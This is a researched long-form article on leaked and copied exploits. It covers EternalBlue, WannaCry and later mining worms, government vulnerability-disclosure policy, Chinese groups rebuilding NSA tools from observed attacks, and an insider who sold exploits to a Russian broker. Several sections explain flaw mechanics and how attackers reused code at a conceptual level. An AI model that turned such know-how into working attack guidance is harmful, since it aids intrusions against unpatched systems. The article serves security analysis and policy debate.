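Slow patching is still common. *Windows Defender 'BlueHammer' vulnerability now exploited as part of malware campaigns* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that attackers were using a flaw in Microsoft's security software in late June 2026, although a patch had been out since 14 April.

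A public exploit does not always lead to a wave of attacks. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, patched two severe flaws. A day later, more than 200 demonstration exploits were circulating, but nine security firms had seen no successful attack, according to Kováč (2026), in *サイバーセキュリティブラックウィークからの教訓* ("Lessons from Cybersecurity Black Week"). The published demonstrations did not work on a standard PHP installation, whereas EternalBlue worked on Windows computers with their usual settings.

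### What the NSA told Microsoft

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before it leaked, the *Washington Post* reported a few days after WannaCry. NSA staff recognised the danger early, and Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) reports that some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to reveal to Microsoft. But IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* cites a former official who called the intelligence the exploit brought in "unreal". A former employee said that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it against the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

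Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* reports that the NSA warned Microsoft only after it learned of the theft. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published screenshots that proved they had EternalBlue, according to Russo, a fellow at Indiana University. The exact date of the NSA's warning is not public, but it was probably before mid-February, when Microsoft digitally signed a fix for Windows XP, as *The Register* later found. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly patches that February and released the fix for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, in bulletin MS17-010.

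The NSA did not warn the public. Administrators saw MS17-010 as one of 18 security bulletins issued the same day, with no sign that thieves already had a working exploit for a flaw it fixed. A public warning would have given administrators a reason to install that patch first, but it would also have shown other attackers which patch to study.

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch. In the invented example, about 210,000 of the million computers would still have been exposed then, nearly all of them either neglected or in organisations that test updates first.

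As WannaCry spread, Microsoft also released free patches for Windows XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003, which it no longer supported. In his blog post *Microsoft*, the security writer Graham Cluley calls this a "highly unusual step". The XP patch had been signed in February, three months earlier, but only customers who paid for extended support could get it. The delay probably made little difference to WannaCry, since Kaspersky found that nearly all the infected computers ran Windows 7, and the patch for that had been available to everyone since March. The emergency patches were more useful against later attackers.

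### Who used EternalBlue afterwards

Before WannaCry, other attackers were already using EternalBlue to spread malware called Adylkuzz. The US security firm Proofpoint found that they had been doing so since April, perhaps on a larger scale than WannaCry, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Adylkuzz made infected computers mine Monero, a cryptocurrency that is hard to trace, and Proofpoint thought it might have reached hundreds of thousands of machines. It also blocked further SMB connections to each infected computer to keep out competing malware, so it may have protected some of its victims from WannaCry.

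Mining suited the exploit better than ransom did, because operators could profit from any number of infected computers without the victims paying or even noticing. In the largest known example, Smominru, Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows computers in January 2018. They had mined Monero worth about $3 million, roughly 20 times what WannaCry's victims paid. The Israeli security firm Guardicore found that Smominru infected another 90,000 computers in August 2019 alone. About a quarter of its victims had been infected more than once, which suggests that many owners had removed the malware without installing the patch.

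WannaMine, another cryptocurrency miner, first tried stolen passwords and used EternalBlue if those failed. There seems to be no reliable count of its victims. CrowdStrike described companies that could not work for days or weeks because the mining took up so much of their computers' processing power.

People who use pirated copies of Windows were especially vulnerable, perhaps because many of them turn off updates. Security Affairs' *Cracked Windows installations are serially infected with EternalBlue exploit code* reports that the German antivirus company Avira was still seeing many repeatedly infected machines more than a year after the two worms.

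Bad Rabbit, a ransomware worm, hit Russia and Ukraine on 24 October 2017. Victims installed it thinking it was a Flash update, and it then spread through their networks. Cisco's researchers traced its exploit code to EternalRomance, which NotPetya had also used, though Kulkarni and colleagues name EternalBlue as one of its exploits and date the attack to mid-November. Kaspersky counted only about 200 targets. Britain later attributed the attack to the GRU, the Russian military intelligence agency behind NotPetya.

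APT28, a different group of GRU hackers, used EternalBlue for spying. In July 2017 the group, which had reused Hacking Team's exploits two years earlier, emailed a fake reservation form to hotels in at least seven European countries and one Middle Eastern country. After someone opened the form, the hackers used EternalBlue to move through the hotel's network towards the computers that controlled the Wi-Fi. FireEye, which discovered the campaign, believed the hackers were targeting travelling officials and business people, though it did not see them steal guests' passwords. APT28 had been able to write or buy zero-days, but a three-month-old public exploit was good enough here because hotels are slow to patch.

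### Did EternalBlue hit Baltimore?

In May 2019, RobbinHood ransomware locked thousands of Baltimore's city government computers, and officials estimated the cost at $18 million. The *New York Times* reported that EternalBlue had been a key component of the attack. Shen (2019) pointed out in *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool* that Microsoft's patch had been available for two years and that the city had apparently ignored the warning.

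The NSA denied the report. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said the agency had told him that the attackers had not used EternalBlue to get in or to spread. Joe Stewart, an independent malware analyst, examined a sample of RobbinHood and found no trace of the exploit in it. That rules out the ransomware spreading itself with EternalBlue, as WannaCry did, but an intruder could still have run the exploit as a separate tool before starting the ransomware. The *Times* relied on unnamed security experts who had been briefed on the case. Nobody has published the technical evidence that would settle the claim, so Baltimore is a poor example of the leak's long-term harm.

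### How many computers are still exposed?

Published counts of vulnerable computers differ by a factor of hundreds, mainly because they measure different things. By July 2017, users of a free scanner called Eternal Blues had checked more than 8 million addresses and found over 50,000 vulnerable computers, according to Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*. That is less than 1% of the addresses, but the article also says one computer in nine was vulnerable, a figure that probably excludes the many addresses where no computer answered. One network of almost 10,000 computers had only two vulnerable ones, which would have been enough to let a worm in.

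*Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) reported that up to 1.7 million internet-connected devices were still vulnerable, while the search engine Shodan showed about a million. For *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (2022), Kopriva searched Shodan in July 2022 and found 5,565 vulnerable devices, most of them in Russia, Taiwan, the United States, Japan and India. Some were certainly decoys set up by researchers, though he thought fewer than half were.

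Patching can hardly explain a fall of more than 99 per cent in three years. The 2019 figures probably include computers that exposed the old version of SMB to the internet, whether or not they had the patch. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of companies still run software with WannaCry flaw* seems to make the same mistake. The survey behind it found that 88 per cent of one security company's customers had at least one device running the old version in early 2021. Running the old version is a bad sign, but a patched computer can do so without having the flaw.

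Internet scans also miss computers behind firewalls, which probably include some of those that have stayed vulnerable the longest. Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144* lists ultrasound machines and laboratory equipment among the affected products. Hospitals keep such equipment for many years and often have to wait for the manufacturer before updating it. The same page shows that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities only in February 2022, with a patching deadline that August.

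Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for EternalBlue in 2025 or 2026, but the number is probably still falling as old machines break down. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SANS Stormcast Friday, December 19th, 2025* (2025) reports that the number of internet-facing systems with two long-obsolete versions of web encryption fell by about half during 2025.

### What a detection count measures

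Recorded attack attempts rose while the number of vulnerable computers was presumably falling. Bitdefender's *EternalBlue Still Infecting Endpoints as Businesses Fail to Upgrade Systems* reports three times as many scans for the flaw in December 2018 as in that January. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that the company's products detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware combined in the first half of 2019.

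A detection means that a security product recognised an attempt to use an exploit, and usually blocked it. The target may have had the patch, in which case the attempt would have failed anyway. A single infected computer can attack thousands of others every day for years without anyone directing it, and each attempt may add to the count. Security tests can also add to it. Verdict reported that ESET thought part of the rise in its EternalBlue detections around the start of 2019 came from companies' security staff testing their own networks. The figures leave out computers without security software, which are among the most likely to be infected.

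A sudden jump in detections can still be informative if another event explains it. ESET's EternalBlue detections peaked in mid-April 2018, a few days before researchers described a campaign that used the exploit to spread the Satan ransomware, according to Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit*.

Recent reports give no usable total for EternalBlue, but attacks on other old flaws remain common. TechRadar cites SonicWall's count of 67 million attempts in the UK in 2025 to exploit a single flaw in Hikvision security cameras. Seqrite's *India Cyber Threat Report 2026* records over 8 million detections of malicious Windows shortcut files in a year, and still recommends installing a 2010 patch for one of the flaws used by Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The same report gives 3,075 affected customers but only 394 detections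 for one flaw in website software, so it must count the two differently. ESET's threat report for the first half of 2026 mostly shows trends because absolute numbers are easy to misinterpret.

### Should governments keep flaws secret?

Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping, selling or using them. He also accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for security and said customers had to install updates.

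The missile comparison understates one problem, because thieves can copy an exploit without limit while the owner still has it. It also leaves out patching, a defense against exploits that has no equivalent for missiles.

Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended the government's position in *Lawfare* in August 2017. He argued that rivals would keep their own exploits even if the United States disclosed the flaws it knew about, and that WannaCry and NotPetya had spread because people had not installed an available patch. Other officials stressed what the government would lose through disclosure, since agencies use undisclosed flaws to track terrorists and foreign spies and to identify attackers.

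The US government weighs these interests in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after years of keeping them mostly secret. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military, the police and civilian departments such as Commerce and Energy. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year. The rules allow exceptions, such as when an agency has bought an exploit under a contract that forbids disclosure.

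In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. It did not say how long it had used them first, and the percentage gives a minor flaw the same weight as the one EternalBlue exploited. The government has since reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had withheld in earlier years, but it did not report how many it still holds. Techdirt complained that, in EternalBlue's case, the NSA seemed to have turned to the review process only when it could no longer stop the leak.

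Some critics, including Herr and Schneier (2017) in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, accept that a modern intelligence agency needs access to some undisclosed flaws. They disagree with the government about how many it should keep and for how long. The answer depends partly on how often someone else finds the same flaws.

### How often do others find the same flaw?

Two research teams published estimates in 2017. Ablon and Bogart's estimate of 5.7 per cent a year applies to a private stock of exploits whose owner removes those for publicly known flaws once a year.

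In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead studied flaws reported to software makers and counted how many had a second, independent report. They included only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
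| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The gap is wider over short periods. Within three months, a second person had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, compared with less than 1 per cent of those in RAND's data.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of flaws in each dataset. Exploit developers choose usable flaws that they hope nobody else will find, while public reports also include many that are easy to find. The two teams also counted different events. The Harvard team counted a flaw if any two separate finders reported it, even if one was an outside researcher and the other was Google's own automated testing system, while the RAND team counted a flaw only if a particular private group already held it and someone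 made it public.

Both methods miss discoveries. If a Russian agency found one of the flaws in RAND's sample and kept it secret, Ablon and Bogart could not have known. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point, which matters because critics worry most about rediscovery by secretive adversaries. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only until a patch came out, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. On the other hand, some of their finders may have followed each other's work, so some matches may not have been independent.

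Both datasets also have practical weaknesses. RAND had usable dates for only 127 exploits, and other researchers cannot check them because the data are private. Herr and colleagues at Harvard had to correct the first version of their paper, which had counted some automatic duplicates as rediscoveries. They also dropped its suggestion that rediscovered US government secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year, because they concluded that nobody outside government knows enough about its stockpile to estimate the share.

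Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, a US company that sells exploits, also disputed RAND's estimate that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the figure closer to one year. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because in RAND's own data, exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. Exploits that a government buys will therefore probably not last as long as those it writes itself.

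The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for five years. If outsiders have a steady 5.7 per cent chance of finding a flaw each year, their chance of finding it within five years is about one in four. At 12.7 per cent a year, it is about one in two. The yearly chance may not be steady, since most second reports of flaws in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first. A tool that lets many people search the same code could also raise the chance of discovery, and AI companies now know of undisclosed flaws that their models have found.

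Neither estimate includes theft, which is how criminals got EternalBlue. The damage from a theft depends on how many computers have the patch by the time others use the exploit. If the NSA had reported the flaw a year before WannaCry, about 51,000 of the million computers in the invented example would have been exposed, instead of 210,000. If it had reported the flaw five years before, about 9,000 would have been exposed. Microsoft also still supported Windows XP then, so XP users would have received the patch with their ordinary updates.

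## Tools copied from attacks before any public leak

An exploit has to reach the target's computer to work, so anyone monitoring that computer or its network can copy all or part of it. Two Chinese groups had their own versions of NSA exploits more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the originals, and at least one of the groups probably built its version from a recorded attack.

### What an attack gives away

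How much a watcher gets depends on where the watcher looks.

| Source | What it holds | What the watcher still has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded network traffic | The messages that set off the flaw, and any code sent with them | A program that produces such messages for other computers and other versions of the software |
| An infected computer | Compiled files, such as implants and exploits that run on the computer itself | Any changes, which are slow to make without the source code |
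| A seized or hacked attack server | Exploits, implants, scripts and sometimes source code | Often little more than new server addresses and keys |

Recorded network traffic is the hardest source to copy a tool from. An exploit calculates some values, such as memory addresses, for each target, and a recording contains the results but not the calculation. The recording also covers only the software version the target was running. An infected computer may hold whole files, but anything that ran only in memory disappears when the machine restarts.

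Someone who copies nearly all of a tool's components may still need to do more work before it can be used. Researchers at the mobile security firm iVerify captured DarkSword's modules from a live attack site, but had to set up their own server to deliver them before they could fully infect a test phone.

In *Walking in your enemy's shadow*, Kaspersky researchers Guerrero-Saade and Raiu (2017) describe how one intelligence agency can spy on another's hacking, which they call fourth-party collection. An agency that taps the right cables can copy tools and stolen data travelling between a victim and the attackers' server without leaving a trace. Otherwise it can break into the server. This may be easier than it sounds, because people skilled at breaking into computers are often no better than others at protecting their own.

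Kaspersky found signs that intruders had broken into the systems of two hacking groups. Its researchers discovered a backdoor on a server belonging to the spying group NetTraveler. Someone else had apparently installed it, since the group already had full access. In 2014 someone briefly added an invisible image to a control panel of the group Energetic Bear, probably to identify whoever logged in. Neither case shows that the intruders took any tools, but whoever installed the NetTraveler backdoor could have.

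### Buckeye used DoublePulsar in 2016

In May 2019, Symantec's *Buckeye* reported that a Chinese group had used a variant of DoublePulsar, the NSA's Windows backdoor, a year before the Shadow Brokers published it. The group is APT3, which Symantec calls Buckeye. It also reused one of Hacking Team's Flash exploits in 2015. Researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, and in November 2017 the United States charged three Chinese nationals over its attacks on Siemens, Trimble and Moody's Analytics, according to SecurityWeek.

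The first known attack was on a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016. The attackers used one of Buckeye's own backdoors to deliver a tool that Symantec calls Bemstour, which was built to break into Windows computers and install DoublePulsar. An hour later they used Bemstour against an educational institution in Belgium. In September 2016 they attacked an educational institution in Hong Kong with a version that also worked on 64-bit computers and newer releases of Windows. On 64-bit machines it left out DoublePulsar and ran the attackers' commands directly, usually to create new user accounts. Symantec thought the attackers were probably after information.

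Bemstour exploited two flaws, both zero-days in 2016. The first, CVE-2017-0143, made Windows confuse two types of SMB message and write data past the end of a buffer. The NSA's EternalRomance and EternalSynergy used the same flaw. To exploit it, an attacker also had to learn where certain items were in the target's memory.

Buckeye used the second flaw, CVE-2019-0703, to get a memory address it needed for the attack. According to *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), the flaw involved named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data. When a client asked for a pipe's reference number, Windows instead sent back the memory address of an internal record. That record led to a function that Windows ran when the connection closed. Once the attackers knew the address, they could use the first flaw to alter the record, then close the connection to make Windows run their code.

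Microsoft patched the first flaw in March 2017, along with the others the NSA had used, and the second on 12 March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it.

### Traffic, a server or an insider?

Symantec considered three ways Buckeye might have obtained the NSA's tools. The group could have recorded an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from the traffic, found them on a badly secured NSA server, or received them from an insider. Symantec thought the technical evidence favoured the first explanation. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the framework for running the NSA's exploits, which suggests it had only a few of the tools. It would probably have obtained more from an insider or a server.

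Lechtik and Grossman, of the Israeli security firm Check Point, then found more support for this explanation. Bemstour's developers had written its SMB messages by hand using fixed numbers, including session numbers that normally change with every connection. The program also contained unused fragments of messages with similar session numbers, and what looked like the names of computers on someone's network. The developers seem to have copied all of this from recorded traffic.

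The way Buckeye reused the two NSA tools also fits copying from network traffic. DoublePulsar crosses the network as finished code, so a recording would include it, and Buckeye's copy was largely unchanged. The program that carries out the exploit stays with the attacker, and Buckeye had written its own. Its exploit was simpler in some respects, since it made three changes to the target's memory where EternalRomance needed 24, but it was slightly more likely to crash the computer. To build it, the developers had to work out parts of Windows that Microsoft had never documented. Copying from traffic therefore saved Buckeye the work of finding the main flaw, but it still had to do most of the engineering.

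Lechtik and Grossman also argued that a group with the NSA's actual exploit would not have needed to find a second zero-day. This argument is less conclusive, because a thief who had only EternalRomance would still have needed something new for Windows 8. Microsoft had blocked EternalRomance's method of finding memory addresses in Windows 8, and the NSA got around this in EternalSynergy by borrowing a method from another of its exploits. The session numbers are not decisive either, since they might come from recordings of the developers' own tests. The researchers accepted that they could not prove their case beyond doubt.

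If they are right, the recording probably came from a Chinese computer that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it. It could also have come from a computer elsewhere that Buckeye had already broken into.

Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar supported newer versions of Windows than the copy the Shadow Brokers leaked, so it was probably a later version. Symantec thought the NSA might have added the extra layer that disguised the code, whereas Lechtik and Grossman concluded that Buckeye had added it, apparently to hide the code's American origin.

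### Bemstour outlasted Buckeye

Symantec saw no more of Buckeye's known malware after the middle of 2017, but someone went on using Bemstour. In June 2017 attackers used it with a different backdoor, Filensfer, against an organisation in Luxembourg, and between June and September they also attacked targets in the Philippines and Vietnam. The attacks continued until at least September 2018. The latest sample Symantec found was compiled on 23 March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw.

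By then anyone could download DoublePulsar, so its presence did little to identify the attackers. Bemstour is better evidence, because it was not in the Shadow Brokers' files and exploited an undisclosed flaw. Buckeye may have replaced its other tools after the publicity, or given Bemstour to an associated group. Another security company had privately told Symantec about attacks that combined Filensfer with one of Buckeye's backdoors, so the attackers in Luxembourg may have been Buckeye itself.

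### Jian, a copy of the NSA's EpMe

The evidence of copying is stronger for Jian, an exploit used by APT31, another Chinese group. An attacker who already has limited access to a Windows computer can use Jian to take full control of it. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) showed that APT31 had cloned it from an NSA exploit called EpMe. The two Check Point researchers were tracing the developers of Windows exploits by their coding habits. They searched for other files containing an unusual table of settings from Jian and found two NSA files from the April 2017 release.

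EpMe and Jian exploit the same Windows flaw, CVE-2017-0005. Windows lets a program supply its own printer driver, which the kernel calls while preparing a page. One kernel function used a data structure without checking it, even though the driver could fill it with any values. The attacker filled it with fake graphics objects, one of which pointed to the attacker's code, and the kernel ran that code.

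Two groups can find the same flaw independently, but they would hardly make the same arbitrary choices when they exploit it. Itkin and Cohen found several that matched:

- Both exploits put the fake objects at the same positions in memory, although only the links between the objects matter.
- Both call a window "h", give the print job the number 5, and use a two-character name that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The researchers changed such values in their own reconstruction, and it still worked.
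- Both record details of the Windows version in almost the same format, including a field that neither exploit uses.

These matches show that the exploits had a common origin, and other details show that Jian was copied from the NSA's exploit, EpMe. The NSA's developers had been naming their windows "h" since at least 2008. Jian also contained code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe had a use for this code because it shared a module with another NSA exploit, EpMo, that did work on Windows 2000.

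APT31's developers also seem not to have fully understood the tool they had copied. They changed the numbering of Windows service packs so that 0 would mean an invalid version, but left other code that treated 0 as valid. They also wrote a debugging message about an "overflow", which is a different kind of flaw from the one the tool exploited.

The dates are consistent with this. EpMe belongs to a set of NSA tools from 2013, while the compilation dates in Jian are later: 27 October 2014 for the exploit and 6 May 2015 for the finished tool. Developers can fake compilation dates, so the leftover code is better evidence.

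Jian included settings for both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows that matched the NSA's, and Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained both versions of the EpMe file. Having the files would have made the exploit easier to copy than rebuilding it from network traffic. APT31 could have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target or another network that APT31 was watching. APT31 could also have broken into a server that the NSA was using. The code doesn't show which of these happened.

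The NSA eventually lost the use of its original exploit because APT31 used the copy. The incident response team at Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. Itkin and Cohen saw the source of the report as a hint that APT31 had attacked an American target. On 27 March Microsoft attributed the exploit to APT31. The Shadow Brokers published EpMe less than three weeks later, but nobody publicly connected it to Jian for almost four years.

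### Russian hackers with spyware vendors' exploits

Others have also used private companies' exploits. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes a series of attacks that Google's Threat Analysis Group found between November 2023 and July 2024. The attackers hid code in the websites of Mongolia's cabinet and foreign ministry. Google had moderate confidence that the attackers were APT29, a group that researchers link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

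The exploits resembled those of two spyware vendors, Intellexa and NSO Group:

| Attack | What the exploit did | Closest known match |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 and February 2024 | Broke into Safari on iPhones with iOS 16.6.1 or older | Intellexa's exploit of September 2023, with the same code for setting off the flaw and the same supporting framework |
| July 2024 | Broke into Chrome on Android phones | NSO's exploit of May 2024, with very similar code for setting off the flaw but a different overall design |
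| July 2024 | Escaped from Chrome's sandbox | An earlier Intellexa exploit for a different flaw |

Intellexa and NSO had used the Safari flaw and the first Chrome flaw as zero-days. Patches were available by the time of the Mongolian attacks, so the attackers could compromise only devices that had not been updated. A government website suited the attackers because it attracts officials and draws enough visitors that some will have old software.

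The attackers mainly wanted cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. With someone's cookies, they could open that person's email without a password. In February 2024 they also began targeting cookies for the Mongolian foreign ministry's webmail. Stealing cookies didn't require control of the whole iPhone, so a single browser exploit was enough.

Google did not know how the attackers had obtained the exploits. Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* reports that Lecigne told TechCrunch the attackers had probably bought or stolen them rather than recreated them, given the technical similarities. NSO said that it did not sell to Russia and sold only to vetted agencies in countries allied with the United States and Israel. Even if that is true, a customer could have lost an exploit, or someone who recognised an attack could have recorded it. The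 Chrome exploit fits the recording explanation better than the Safari one does. NSO's version worked on Chrome 107 to 124 and the Russian one only on 121 to 123, as if its developers had only part of the original or had rewritten it.

The iPhone exploit may have come from a common supplier. According to Red Hot Cyber, Google later concluded that Intellexa had probably bought its iPhone exploits from another company, because other vendors and government-backed hackers had used the same framework. The Russians could then have bought the exploit from that supplier or a broker, without taking anything from Intellexa. Both companies' exploits would still have reached people their governments regard as adversaries.

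APT29 has continued to attack phones that lack the latest updates. In October 2026 the French security firm Sekoia found the group's code on the websites of a Ukrainian gas producer, a US chemical industry association and a far-right European party, among others. The group had also copied the site of a luxury hotel near the British Ministry of Defence. IntelFusions' *Russia's APT29 hijacks websites to hack unpatched phones* (2026) reports that every exploit Sekoia recovered targeted a flaw that already had a patch.

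### How copied tools mislead investigators

Analysts often group attacks by shared code, which works well if only one organisation has the code. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu point out that this is no longer true once a tool has been copied. If one agency uses another's malware with its own servers, an analyst may attribute the operation to the wrong group.

Microsoft's attribution of Jian shows that such a mistake can go unnoticed. Microsoft was apparently right that APT31 had used the exploit, but readers would naturally have assumed that APT31 had also discovered the flaw, and so overestimated the group's ability to find zero-days. In the Mongolian attacks, the cookie-stealing program was better evidence of who was responsible than the exploits were, because Google had seen that program in a suspected APT29 campaign in 2021.

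Shared servers cause similar confusion. In 2016 two groups, DarkHotel and ScarCruft, used the same hacked website within weeks of each other. Researchers at Kaspersky and elsewhere at first mistook them for one group. ScarCruft may have noticed DarkHotel's attack and broken into the same site. ScarCruft also copied a Flash exploit from earlier attacks that had delivered FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, making only small changes to the code and the download address.

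Groups also copy each other's methods. The North Korean group Lazarus began using an obscure internet service that, as far as Kaspersky could tell, only one other known spying group, DarkHotel, had used before. The developers of ProjectSauron, an advanced spying platform, adopted methods from four earlier spying tools and avoided the mistakes that had exposed those tools.

The confusion in these cases may have been a side effect, but some hackers cause it deliberately. In 2018 the GRU tried to disrupt the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware designed to look North Korean. Turla, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's FSB, went further and took over an Iranian group's spying system. Lawfare reports that Turla had the keys and understood the control software well enough to issue valid commands. Investigators could have correctly identified the malware as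 Iranian and still blamed the wrong country for the attack.

A copied tool can also contain evidence that its user is not the owner. Hacking Team put a customer number in every copy of its spyware. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu examined samples that appear to come from Callisto's attacks and traced the number to a licence that Hacking Team's engineers used for demonstrations. A government customer would normally have had its own number.

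### Publication is not the start of a leak

Before the Buckeye report, security researchers had mostly discussed this kind of copying as a theoretical risk. Symantec said Buckeye was the first group it had seen recover unknown tools from attacks on itself and use them on others, according to Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*. The discovery of Jian then moved the date of the earliest known copy back to 2014. The NSA had therefore lost exclusive use of EpMe about two and a half years before the Shadow Brokers published it, and of DoublePulsar at least a year before. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) warned that once one outsider has taken over a tool, others can do so in the same way.

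A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret must also consider that others may copy its exploit once it is used. That risk depends on how often the government uses the exploit and against whom, whereas the risk that someone else will find the flaw depends largely on how hard it is to find. Using the exploit against a rival intelligence service is especially risky, because the rival is likely to be watching and to have people who can rebuild what they see. An agency may so have to choose between using its best exploits on its most important targets and keeping them to itself.

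Publication still greatly increased the number of victims. The known attacks with Bemstour reached only a handful of organisations, because Buckeye, like the NSA, wanted to keep the flaws secret. After the leak, WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers. There is no public evidence that anyone had copied EternalBlue itself before the leak.

When attackers copy a tool privately, potential victims get no warning. Microsoft had already issued a patch for EternalRomance by the time the Shadow Brokers published it, but Buckeye's attacks in March 2016 came almost a year before that patch.

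## From a contractor's employee to spies and thieves

Peter Williams worked for a company that wrote exploits and could copy them from its network, so he did not have to rebuild them from a recorded attack. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight of the company's tools to a Russian exploit broker, which US officials say resold them. During 2025 Google found that an iPhone exploit kit called Coruna was being used by a spyware vendor's customer, by suspected Russian spies and by Chinese thieves. Two former employees of Williams's company say the company built at least part of Coruna, but no public evidence proves that Williams sold the kit.

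### Copying code from an isolated network

Williams, an Australian, worked until the mid-2010s for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the NSA. He then joined Linchpin Labs, according to *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025). The US defence contractor L3Harris bought Linchpin and another Australian firm, Azimuth Security, in 2018 and merged them into a subsidiary called Trenchant. Azimuth was known for the tool the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. Trenchant sells exploits only to the US government and close allies.

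The company kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This protects against outsiders, but an employee with access can still plug in a drive. Williams had "super user" access, so he could see all the data on the network and the logs of everyone's activity. In Washington and Sydney, he copied code onto a portable hard drive. He then moved it to his own computer, where he removed anything that pointed to him or Trenchant before sending the code to the buyer. The journalist Kim Zetter reconstructed much of this from court documents for her Zero Day article *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

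### What the broker paid for

In April 2022 Williams opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that says it buys zero-days for customers outside NATO. Prosecutors say he chose the broker because it paid the highest prices on the open market. Nobody has established whether Operation Zero knew who he was.

Williams signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was for about $240,000, and the broker agreed to pay more once it confirmed the exploit worked. In September 2023 Operation Zero advertised payments of $200,000 to $20 million for certain mobile phone exploits, and on 4 December he signed a contract for $2 million. The court documents describe that price as consistent with the advertised bounty, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). For the last tool, in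 June 2025, the broker agreed to pay $300,000 at once and $200,000 in two later instalments.

Paying in instalments protects the buyer, because a patch or even an ordinary update can stop an exploit from working at any time. Williams could earn more by updating a tool after the sale, and in one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. People who downloaded the NSA's firewall exploits had to adapt them to newer software themselves, whereas Operation Zero could pay someone with access to the developers' own code to do it.

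The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, but Williams seems to have received only about $1.3 million before his arrest. Trenchant paid him over $2.25 million in the same period. He estimated to the FBI that the loss of just two of the eight tools cost the company about $35 million, so he may have sold them for far less than they were worth, but Trenchant's evidence about its losses is sealed.

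### The thief oversees the inquiry

In October 2024, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company made Williams its general manager that same month. Trenchant confirmed that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products, and it had Williams supervise the person investigating how this had happened. The investigation found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet.

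In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer at the London office during a video call, and Trenchant later fired him. The developer learned from colleagues that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He told the news site TechCrunch that he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome ones. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the company blamed the developer for thefts Williams had committed. The court documents don't show whether Williams steered suspicion towards the developer.

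Williams kept selling, and sent the broker the eighth tool in June 2025, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. In an interview on 2 July, he told them that an insider could have taken the code without setting off an alarm by copying it to a phone or an external drive. At a second interview, on 6 August, the agents showed him his contracts and records of the payments. He confessed and said he had used the method he had described to them.

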